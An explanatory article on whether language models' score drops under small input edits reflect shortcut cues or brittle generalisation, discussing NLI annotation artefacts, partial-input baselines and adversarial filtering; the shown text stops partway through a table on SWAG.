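# What performance drops under small input changes show about language models: shallow cues or brittle generalisation

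## What do small input changes test, and what could explain a drop?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict words. Researchers judge a model's abilities mainly by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Many researchers now also score the model again after changing each item slightly, for instance by rewording a sentence, adding a "not" or inserting an irrelevant fact, and the new score is often much lower.

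Such a drop has two competing explanations. One is that the model got its original score by using shallow cues and lacks the ability that the benchmark targets. People in the debate informally call this "cheating", without implying that the model intends it. The other is that the model's generalisation is brittle, meaning that it has the ability but applies it unreliably when the input departs from familiar forms. The difference matters in practice because a model that only follows a cue fails on every item where the cue leads to a wrong answer, while a model with an unreliable ability still gets some of those items right.

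### Natural language inference

Much of the early evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a dataset for this task about a hundred times larger than its predecessors, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). They showed crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) the caption of a photograph without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise and offered these hypotheses:

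| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral (left open) |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

SNLI has 570,152 such pairs, with 10,000 reserved for testing. About a tenth of the pairs each got labels from four more workers, and the majority label matched the author's for 91.2% of them.

Photo captions are short and concrete, which limits what SNLI can test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore collected MultiNLI (MNLI), a set of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and government reports. The workers again wrote one hypothesis per label, which leaves annotation artefacts, regularities in the wording that reveal the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta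 and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reported that a simple classifier given only the hypothesis got about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI right, compared with about a third for guessing.

The earlier studies tested fine-tuned models. A researcher takes a model already trained on general text, such as BERT or RoBERTa, trains it further on hundreds of thousands of labelled NLI pairs, and then scores it on pairs it has not seen. Recent studies mostly test prompted large language models. The researcher gives the model an instruction and the item, sometimes with a few solved examples, without training it further.

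Prompting used to work less well than fine-tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama and Mistral models did poorly on most NLI benchmarks without a solved example in the prompt, did much better with one, and hardly improved after about ten. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured 87.8% on MNLI for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 89.3% for OLMo 3 32B, which they only prompted. But similar scores can have different causes. Fine-tuning gives a model ample opportunity to learn the habits of one dataset's writers, whereas a prompted model can have learned them only from its general training text or the examples in the prompt. Showing that prompted models use a shortcut found in fine-tuned ones therefore requires separate evidence.

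### Why an ordinary test set cannot settle the matter

Benchmark makers usually collect one large pool of items and split it at random into a training set and a test set. A model that has only memorised the training items should do poorly on the test set, but one that relies on a rule that works throughout the pool can still score well, even if the rule is wrong in general.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. It could have done so by at least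 three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had used position.

Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and more test pictures of the same sort would not have shown which rule had been learned, because both rules give the same answers on them. A test can distinguish two rules only if it includes items on which they disagree, and small edits are an easy way to make such items. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) applies this argument to language benchmarks and proposes contrast sets, in which experts minimally edit test items, usually so that the right answer changes.

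A test can change the input but leave in place the cue a model relies on. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set from the five genres in its training data and a "mismatched" one from five other genres. The best of the early models that Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones, so the change of genre made almost no difference. But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to much the same instructions in all ten genres, so a cue in their way of writing would have carried over to the mismatched set. The near-equal scores therefore can't rule out that the model relied on such a cue.

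The comparison with cheating goes back to Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinkers blocked his view. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been reacting to small involuntary movements that people made as the taps reached the right number, and von Osten did not know he was making them. The test of the questioner's knowledge is stronger evidence than the blinkers, because blinkers might unsettle a horse that really can add, while a sum is no harder when the questioner doesn't know the answer.

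### Edits that keep the right answer and edits that change it

Researchers call a small edit to an input a perturbation. The edit is label-preserving if the right answer stays the same and label-changing if it does not. With the premise about the two dogs and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", changing "outdoors" to "outside" preserves the label, while changing "are" to "are no" turns entailment into contradiction. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) gives an exception from the task of classifying a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning but change the right answer.

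Different kinds of edits can reveal different errors. A model is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when the right answer has not changed, and over-stable if it keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both errors in systems that reply to technical-support questions. They scored each reply by how well its technical verbs matched those in the reference reply. Machine-generated paraphrases of the input lowered one system's score from 5.94 to 4.25, although a paraphrase should make little difference. Negating the input's main verb barely changed the score, which was 6.06, although a sensible reply to "I don't want some coffee" differs from a reply to "I want some coffee". A study that used only paraphrases would have found the system's over-sensitivity to wording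 but missed its over-stability to negation.

Writers use the terms "overstability" and "over-sensitivity" differently. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to paragraphs that a model had to answer questions about. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in a certain Super Bowl. A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in a "Champ Bowl". Jia and Liang call this overstability because the model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that shares words with it. Judged by the correct answer, the failure counts as over-sensitivity, because the model changed its answer when the correct answer had stayed the same.

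An edit can reveal a shortcut only if the cue leads to the wrong answer on the edited input. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negation. Changing "There are animals outdoors" to "There are no animals outdoors" cannot reveal this rule, because "contradiction" is the right answer. The hypothesis "The field is not empty" can, because the premise about the dogs entails it and the model would still answer "contradiction".

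### Four explanations of a drop

According to the shortcut explanation, the model relied on a cue and kept following it after the edit broke the link between the cue and the right answer. If so, errors should appear where following the cue now gives the wrong answer.

If brittle generalisation explains the drop, the model has learned the intended task but performs it unreliably when the wording or layout is unfamiliar. Errors should then become more frequent as items look less familiar, and should not depend especially on any one cue. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, also lists cue exploitation and limited generalisation under separate headings.

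Another possible explanation is that the model's training text contained the test items (contamination) and the model is reproducing memorised answers. An edit that changes the correct label exposes memorisation when the model still gives the old answer, but a light edit that preserves the label may leave the item recognisable and the score intact. Memorisation and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both raise a score without the model doing the task, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis derive different predictions from them. If memorisation keeps a model accurate on damaged items, accuracy should hold up better on items that appeared in its training text than on those that did not. If shortcuts do, accuracy should hold up better on items whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, whether or not the model has seen them, and this advantage should disappear once the researcher deletes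 the words that carry the cue. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, compared their ordinary NLI scores on full test sets with their scores on the items that overlapped little with the training text, and found virtually no inflation from contamination.

Finally, the test may be at fault. An edit can change the right answer while the answer key stays the same, make an item ambiguous, or make it harder for everybody. NLI items can be ambiguous even before they are edited. Bowman and colleagues point out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if both sentences describe the same event. Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong according to the answer key, and found that all of them left some room for interpretation.

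The best way to check whether the edits made the items harder for everybody is to test people on them too. When Jia and Liang added one randomly chosen distracting sentence to each paragraph, human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while one of the strongest models they tested fell from 80.0 to 46.9. Greater difficulty for everybody can explain a few points of the model's drop, but hardly thirty. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes a further check for models that a researcher can train, which is to fine-tune the model briefly on some of the new items. If the model then does well on both sets, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it still fails on the new items, the weakness lies in the model. If its score on the original items gets worse, the two sets conflict in some way, for example through different artefacts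 or a different mix of labels.

### Two models with the same drop

Human controls and a sound answer key dispose of the faulty test. They do not separate a shortcut from brittle generalisation, and neither does the size of the drop. An invented example makes this plain. On an original test set some cue agrees with the right label in 80% of items, and on an edited set in 60%. Model A always answers as the cue suggests. Model B does the task and ignores the cue, but slips at random on 20% of the original items and 40% of the edited ones. Both models fall from 80% to 60%. Per 100 edited items, their correct answers lie as follows:

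| | Cue agrees with label (60 items) | Cue conflicts with label (40 items) | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 60 correct |
| Model B | 36 correct (60%) | 24 correct (60%) | 60 correct |

A mixture of the two shows the same overall drop. Suppose a model follows the cue on a randomly chosen share *p* of the items and treats the rest as model B does. On the edited set, it scores *p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) where the cue agrees and 0.6(1 − *p*) where the cue conflicts, so the gap between the two scores is *p*. If *p* is 0.45, the model gets 78% of the agreeing items and 33% of the conflicting ones. Whatever *p* is, the model scores 80% overall on the original set and 60% on the edited set, so only the split by cue shows how much it relied on the cue.

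Geirhos and colleagues recommend that, in doubtful cases, researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. They adapt this default from a rule for interpreting animal behaviour. It is a reasonable guard against hasty praise, but applying it to the two overall scores alone would wrongly classify model B as a cue-follower.

Item-level results are therefore more informative than averages, which can show no drop even when individual answers are unstable. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, observes that when both are mostly right, their few errors are the most informative about how their strategies differ. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, found that swapping in easily confused words left the average accuracy of several models on a multiple-choice benchmark almost unchanged, although about fifty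 answers changed on each model, because gains and losses cancelled out.

In real data, items on which the cue conflicts with the label may also be harder in themselves, which would create a gap even for a model that ignores the cue. The researcher also has to test for the right cue. If they sort the edited items by an irrelevant feature, model A scores about 60% in both groups and looks like model B. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), for example, sorted benchmark items by whether simple classifiers could predict the answer from single words and word pairs. It found only a subtle effect on large language models and cautioned that the models might still depend on other cues.

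A model that uses a cue may still be able to do without it. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) studied a commonsense reasoning benchmark in which some answers could be guessed from single words. BERT used those words when they were available, but it did about as well on a balanced version of the benchmark where they no longer helped.

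## How do cues to the answer enter test data, and which of them are shortcuts?

Researchers can sort test items by a cue only if they know the data contain it. In NLI, many known cues come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses.

### How writers' habits leave cues

For each caption, SNLI workers had to write one true, one possibly true and one false sentence. Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word in these sentences, called hypotheses, was associated with each label, and the pattern suggests that workers used a few quick strategies. For true sentences, they made the caption vaguer, changing "dog" to "animal", "guitar" to "instrument" and exact numbers to "some" or "at least". For possibly true sentences, they added something the caption neither confirmed nor ruled out, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a cause or a purpose. For false sentences, which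 are labelled "contradiction", they added a negation or named an activity incompatible with what the people in the photograph were doing, which is why "sleeping" is associated with that label. "Cat" is also associated with it, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". In the entailed hypothesis, there are "at least three people" on the dock. In the neutral one, the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradictory one, she is "not taking money" for any of them. Someone who knew how annotators tend to write each type of hypothesis could guess all three labels without seeing the premise.

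The recipes also affect length. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written true sentences by deleting words from the caption. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8% contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The instructions may have encouraged all this. Their example about the two dogs, quoted in the previous section, turns "dogs" into "animals", drops the number, mentions the outdoors, and makes the neutral sentence by adding "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, but they can't confirm it from their data because they did not repeat the task with a different example.

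The artefact in SNLI is that "animal" appears far more often in entailed hypotheses than in others. None of these hypotheses is wrong, and a model that learns from them that dogs are animals has learned something true. Someone who checks the items one at a time will therefore not notice the artefact, but a model trained on half a million of them can easily learn it.

### Scoring a model on part of the item

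Researchers look for such regularities with a partial-input baseline. They keep only one part of each training and test item, train a new model on that part, and test it. If the model scores higher than it would by always giving the most common label, that part contains cues to some of the labels.

For their hypothesis-only classifier, Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It got about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI right. On MultiNLI it did almost as well on the mismatched items (52.3%) as on the matched ones (53.9%), which confirms that cues in the workers' writing carry over to new genres. The classifier must be adding up many small cues, since even the words most strongly tied to a label are not very frequent. In SNLI, none of the top five words for contradiction occurs in more than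 3.2% of the contradictions.

Writing to order is not the only source of cues. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It clearly beat the most common label on six of them:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowdworkers | 34.3% | 69.0% |
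| MultiNLI (matched) | crowdworkers | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | templates filled in from another task's labels | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| SciTail | science questions and answers turned into statements | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | computer programs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | premises with a word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% |

The two crowd-written datasets show the largest gains over always guessing the most common label, but the gains on the other datasets have different causes. In FN+, the premise "That is the way the system works" might be turned into the hypothesis "That is the road the system works", which is both not entailed and ungrammatical. In samples that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model could apparently improve its score by using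 grammaticality as a cue.

SPR items concern properties of the people and things in a sentence, such as whether something was sentient. The hypothesis-only model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Both can be judged from world knowledge without the premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias, "not strictly wrong" for language understanding, though such items do not test inference from a premise. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from writers' habits, faulty text or world knowledge, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

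### How much the early models owed to these cues

Gururangan and colleagues also split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. They then tested three of the best NLI models of the time on each part. The strongest, DIIN, got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

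The scores are compatible with DIIN following the classifier's cues on only some items. A model that followed only those cues would get every hard item wrong, but DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right on SNLI. If it followed the cues on a random share of items and did the task on the rest, like the mixed model in the previous section, that share would equal the gap between its scores on easy and hard items, which is about 21% on SNLI and 24% on matched MultiNLI.

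Even these figures depend on the hard items being no harder in themselves, which is doubtful. Items with wrong or debatable labels are likely to end up among the hard ones, because the usual cues then point away from the recorded answer, and they lower every model's score there. On the other hand, DIIN may have used cues that fastText could not detect, which the gap would not reflect.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

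A hypothesis-only model can also miss a cue because the cue isn't in the hypothesis. With the deleted-word recipe, for example, only a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis can tell that the hypothesis uses only words from its premise. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two corrupted versions of SNLI to show how much a hypothesis-only model can miss.

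For one version they copied every item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different labels and can do no better than guess. A model with the full input reads the answer off the premise. Since a premise-only baseline would expose this trick, the other version hides the label in a pair of code words, one placed in the premise and one in the hypothesis:

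| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one code word alone gives no information about the answer, but the pair determines it. Both partial-input baselines therefore fail on these codes, while a model that has learned the nine combinations gets a perfect score without understanding any of the sentences.

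Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these items, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when "camera" was added. It may have learned this from similar training items, several of which paired a premise about children smiling at a camera with a false hypothesis about a crying child.

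Feng and colleagues count the extra noun as an artefact because it looks useless to people. That may be a little too strict, since a person told only that a child is facing a camera might also guess that the child is smiling. But that guess would draw on knowledge of photographs, and the task is to say what follows from a sentence. The result still shows that real data can contain cues that the standard baseline misses.

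A hypothesis-only score also depends on the ability of the model used as the baseline. One of the four datasets on which Poliak and colleagues' model gained nothing asks what a pronoun refers to. It derives the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" from "People raise dogs because they are obedient". A reader can judge from the hypothesis alone that this is likelier than "People raise dogs because people are obedient". The 2018 network could not, but a model with more knowledge might. A low hypothesis-only score, such as the one *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports for its own items, therefore rules out only the cues that the tested model could find in the hypothesis.

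### Items written by language models

Dataset builders increasingly have language models write the items, which is cheaper and faster than hiring people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested whether this removes the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers, and had each model write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and for the evaluation premises. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses.

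The machine-written text is more repetitive than SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times in about 134,000 training pairs, 92% of them in contradictions, and the phrase "sitting on a bench" occurs more than 10,000 times in Mistral's set. A very simple classifier that saw only the ten most informative words got over 60% on each machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Poor labelling does not explain the difference, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

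The models also shared some of the crowdworkers' habits. A BERT classifier trained only on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on the human ones. GPT-4 and Llama-2 often used general words like "person" for entailments, and all three models embellished their neutral sentences. Some cues again matched words from the examples in the instructions. "There", the first word of the example entailment, was a strong sign of entailment in GPT-4's and Mistral's sets but not in SNLI, and "catch", from the example neutral sentence, was a sign of neutral hypotheses in Llama-2's set. This supports the idea that examples in the instructions shape what a writer produces, although the evidence here is only about language models.

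The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI came from a large pool of workers, and its guidelines told them not to reuse sentences. A language model that handles each premise in a separate request cannot check whether it has already written thousands of sentences about people swimming. Proebsting and Poliak also used a single prompt and did not filter the output, and the three models are now old. It is an open question whether newer models repeat themselves as much under better instructions. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a machine-written test is free of artefacts, and a test builder can check by running the same baseline.

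### Choosing an answer without the question

Many benchmarks for large language models consist of multiple-choice questions, which can be checked for cues in the answer choices by leaving out the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with three widely used benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). They tested four existing language models rather than training new ones on the reduced items. Each prompt gave 5 to 25 solved examples without questions, then four answer choices, and asked for the letter of the right one. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always gives the most frequent correct letter. Llama-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline. HellaSwag's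 right answers come from people and its wrong ones from a language model, so a difference in style may reveal some of the right answers.

Shortcuts are only one possible explanation for this, and Balepur and colleagues tested three. To check for memorised answers, they supplied the question and made the choices useless, for example by printing the right answer four times. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could then beat the baseline, and this happened just once, by a small margin. The test would miss a model that had memorised the items with the choices in a different order.

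Another possibility is that individual choices look right or wrong by themselves, as when a model rejects any answer containing "always". Balepur and colleagues therefore had the models classify each choice separately as true or false. A model that marked *k* choices true, including the right one, scored 1/*k*, the chance of picking the right one at random from those *k*. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four choices together, so comparing the choices seems to have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better when they classified the choices separately.

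One explanation is that a model infers the missing question from the choices. For example, if the choices are four planets and only one is a gas giant, the model could guess that the question is about gas giants. Balepur and colleagues asked models to write a question that fitted the choices and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as choosing an answer directly. They also examined 50 of Llama-2's correct answers on ARC by hand. In 43 of them, one of the choices answered the generated question, and in 42% of those 43, the generated question had the same meaning as the original.

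Reconstructing a question is a kind of reasoning, so calling it a shallow cue would stretch the term. But the benchmark still does not test what its makers intended, because answering its items was supposed to require the question. The experiment also does not show that a model goes through these steps when it simply picks a letter. Agreement between the two methods on which items they got right was only moderate, averaging 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. All four models are more than two years old, so the figures can't be taken to represent current models. Larger models tended to do better without the question, which is a reason to repeat the check on each new generation.

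### Should any single word predict the label?

Baselines reveal regularities but not which of them are illegitimate. The word "amazing" predicts a positive film review, which seems legitimate given what the word means. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature of the input carries any information about the label on its own. With two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = 0, this means that *p*(*y* = 1 | *x*) = 0.5 for every feature *x*, such as the presence of one word.

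"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" argues that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because the meaning of a sentence depends on how its parts combine. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. On this view, the word's correlation with praise reflects how often reviewers use it to praise something, and a dataset meant to test understanding should not contain that correlation.

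Real datasets depart from this standard because their writers have biases. Gardner and colleagues model a bias as rejection sampling. A writer draws an item from an unbiased pool, and if it contains the feature *x* but has the label *y* = 0, the writer discards it with probability *r* and draws again. Take 100 draws containing the feature, 50 with each label. The writer keeps all 50 with *y* = 1 and on average 50(1 − *r*) of the others, so among the items kept

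*p*(*y* = 1 | *x*) = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

Without bias this is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as *r* rises to 1. Gardner and colleagues intend the model as a rough approximation of the result, and don't claim that people actually write this way.

A statistical test can then show whether a word's link with a label is stronger than chance would produce. It uses the quantity

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*),

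where *p̂* is the observed share of the word's occurrences that have the label, *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, and *n* is the number of occurrences. Suppose that writers discard a fifth of the items in which a word goes with the "wrong" label, so that *r* = 0.2 and the expected share is 1/1.8, or 0.556. If the word occurs 100 times and the observed share matches this, *z* is about 1.1, which chance alone could easily produce. With 1,000 occurrences *z* is about 3.5, which it rarely would. Collecting more items from the same writers does nothing to remove the bias. The share stays near 0.556, and the evidence that something is wrong becomes stronger.

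Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, with *p*₀ set to one third because there are three labels. They tested 28,000 different words, so some would look significant by chance, and they used a much stricter threshold than usual to account for this. In the two-label example, it would require a *z* of about 5, which a word with *r* = 0.2 reaches only after some 2,000 occurrences. A very large number of SNLI's words still exceeded the threshold.

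Many of the significant words were common ones with a slight skew, which earlier studies had missed because they concentrated on the most skewed words. For the neutral label, the two words with the highest *z* were "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose. A random sample of about a quarter of the training data had far fewer significant words, as expected if smaller datasets only make the same bias harder to detect.

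Under this model, hiring more writers should help with personal quirks, since one writer's favourite words dilute another's, but it can't help with a bias that all of them share, such as one induced by the instructions. Editing existing items can help if the edits change the label at the right rate. Suppose 60% of the items containing some word are positive, and an editor flips the label in a random share *s* of them while leaving the word in place. The share of positive items after editing is then 0.6(1 − *s*) + 0.4*s*. With *s* = 0.5 this is 50%. With *s* = 1 it is 40%, so the word becomes a cue to the negative label instead.

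Gardner and colleagues examined existing sets of expert edits. Most word cues had disappeared from a set of edited yes/no questions, but word cues remained about as common in a set of edited film reviews, where nearly every edit had changed the label.

### Words that predict the label and words that determine it

Treating every correlation as spurious groups very different cases together. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing" in a collection where reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls a word informative if its presence changes the probability of the label, and calls the label counterfactually invariant to the word if replacing the word would not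 change the label. "Pizza" is informative although the label is invariant to it, and Eisenstein thinks researchers should try to remove this combination. A model that relies on "pizza" is also likely to fail on other data, since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult.

Eisenstein uses a tiny grammar to show how demanding Gardner and colleagues' standard is. Every review consists of a subject, a verb phrase that is either plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and an adjective. A positive review of a pizza uses "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one uses "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If 90% of both positive and negative reviews use the plain form, the verb phrase carries no information about the sentiment, but 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive. To make the adjective uninformative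 as well, reviewers would have to use the negated form in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. People don't write like that, and nobody would call it a bias that they don't. Each additional rule in the grammar adds more such conditions, so he expects real text to satisfy them only in "vanishingly rare" cases.

In the perfectly balanced case, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either word reverses it. A dataset can therefore pass the test for single words even though its labels depend directly on those words.

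Balancing single words also leaves phrases unbalanced, and a phrase can be a cue too. Eisenstein cites Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), who examined the limits of balancing datasets, on this point. In the balanced grammar, "wasn't delicious" always predicts a negative review. Relying on such a phrase might be a shortcut in a longer text, because the rest of the review could outweigh it. In this grammar, though, a competent reader should rely on it, and balancing it away would leave nothing in the text to indicate the sentiment. Balancing therefore has no natural stopping point, so someone has to decide which regularities belong to the task. Eisenstein's main conclusion is that this decision requires knowledge of the task and can't be made from the statistics alone.

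His distinction is less clear for the NLI cues than for the pizza example. Length is clearly a shortcut, since padding a hypothesis with redundant words doesn't change the correct label. But adding "not" to a hypothesis often does change it, and so does replacing "dog" with "cat". Adding a purpose makes a hypothesis uncertain if the premise doesn't mention one. A model that ignored these words would be worse at the task.

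The mistake is to use these words without the premise. "Cat" makes a hypothesis false when the photograph shows only dogs, and "to catch a stick" leaves the hypothesis undecided unless the premise mentions the stick. In NLI, "shortcut" therefore describes a rule more accurately than a word. The rule "contradiction if the hypothesis contains a negation" is a shortcut because it skips the comparison between premise and hypothesis on which the label depends, and it fails when the premise makes the negated sentence true.

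### A cue in the data and a cue in use

Finding such a rule in a dataset does not show that a model follows it. A hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on the hypothesis, but a model that also receives the premise can use the premise too. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge this about their own results, citing Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), who found that NLI models do use the premise even though they could score well without it. Similarly, a model that can guess a multiple-choice answer from the choices alone may well use the question when it is given.

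Gardner and colleagues tested the influence of single words more directly. They gave an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI one word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-*z* words than with the low-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2.2 points for entailment, the one label they report.

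So the fine-tuned models had learned some of the skew in their training data, and apparently more of it from the larger dataset, though the two models also differ in design. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, a lone word is a very unnatural input, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. The experiment also gives little evidence about prompted models that haven't been fine-tuned on SNLI.

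## What does a low score on adversarially filtered data show?

A list of suspicious words covers only the cues that researchers know how to count. Adversarial filtering is meant to remove the others too. The dataset builder chooses a model, then removes the items it answers easily or replaces the wrong answers it easily rules out, assuming that artefacts made them easy. Models of the time scored far below people on the resulting tests, and the builders suspected that shortcuts had inflated scores on earlier benchmarks. A low score supports this suspicion only if the filter removed artefacts and little else.

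### Replacing the wrong answers that a model can detect

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built SWAG, a test of common sense about everyday events. Each item gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and the model must choose the most likely of four endings. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and a wrong one has her sitting on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

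The right ending usually comes from the real next caption. For the wrong ones, a small language model wrote 1,023 candidates per item, and the researchers selected among them in a loop:

1. They split the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones.
2. In the smaller part, they looked for wrong endings that the classifier rated below the real one, and replaced two per item with candidates that it rated higher.
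3. They repeated this with new random splits until the classifier did little better than chance.
4. Crowdworkers then ranked the endings, and the researchers dropped wrong endings that a worker had called gibberish or ranked first.

The classifier combined four simple models that used stylistic features such as length and word choice. After filtering, fastText, which had exposed the artefacts in SNLI, got only 29% of SWAG's items right from the endings alone, where guessing gives 25%. Given the full item, the best model at release scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%. But a model stronger than fastText got about 43% when given only the endings, and Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained.

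BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how, by training and testing it on reduced versions of the items:

| What BERT received | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

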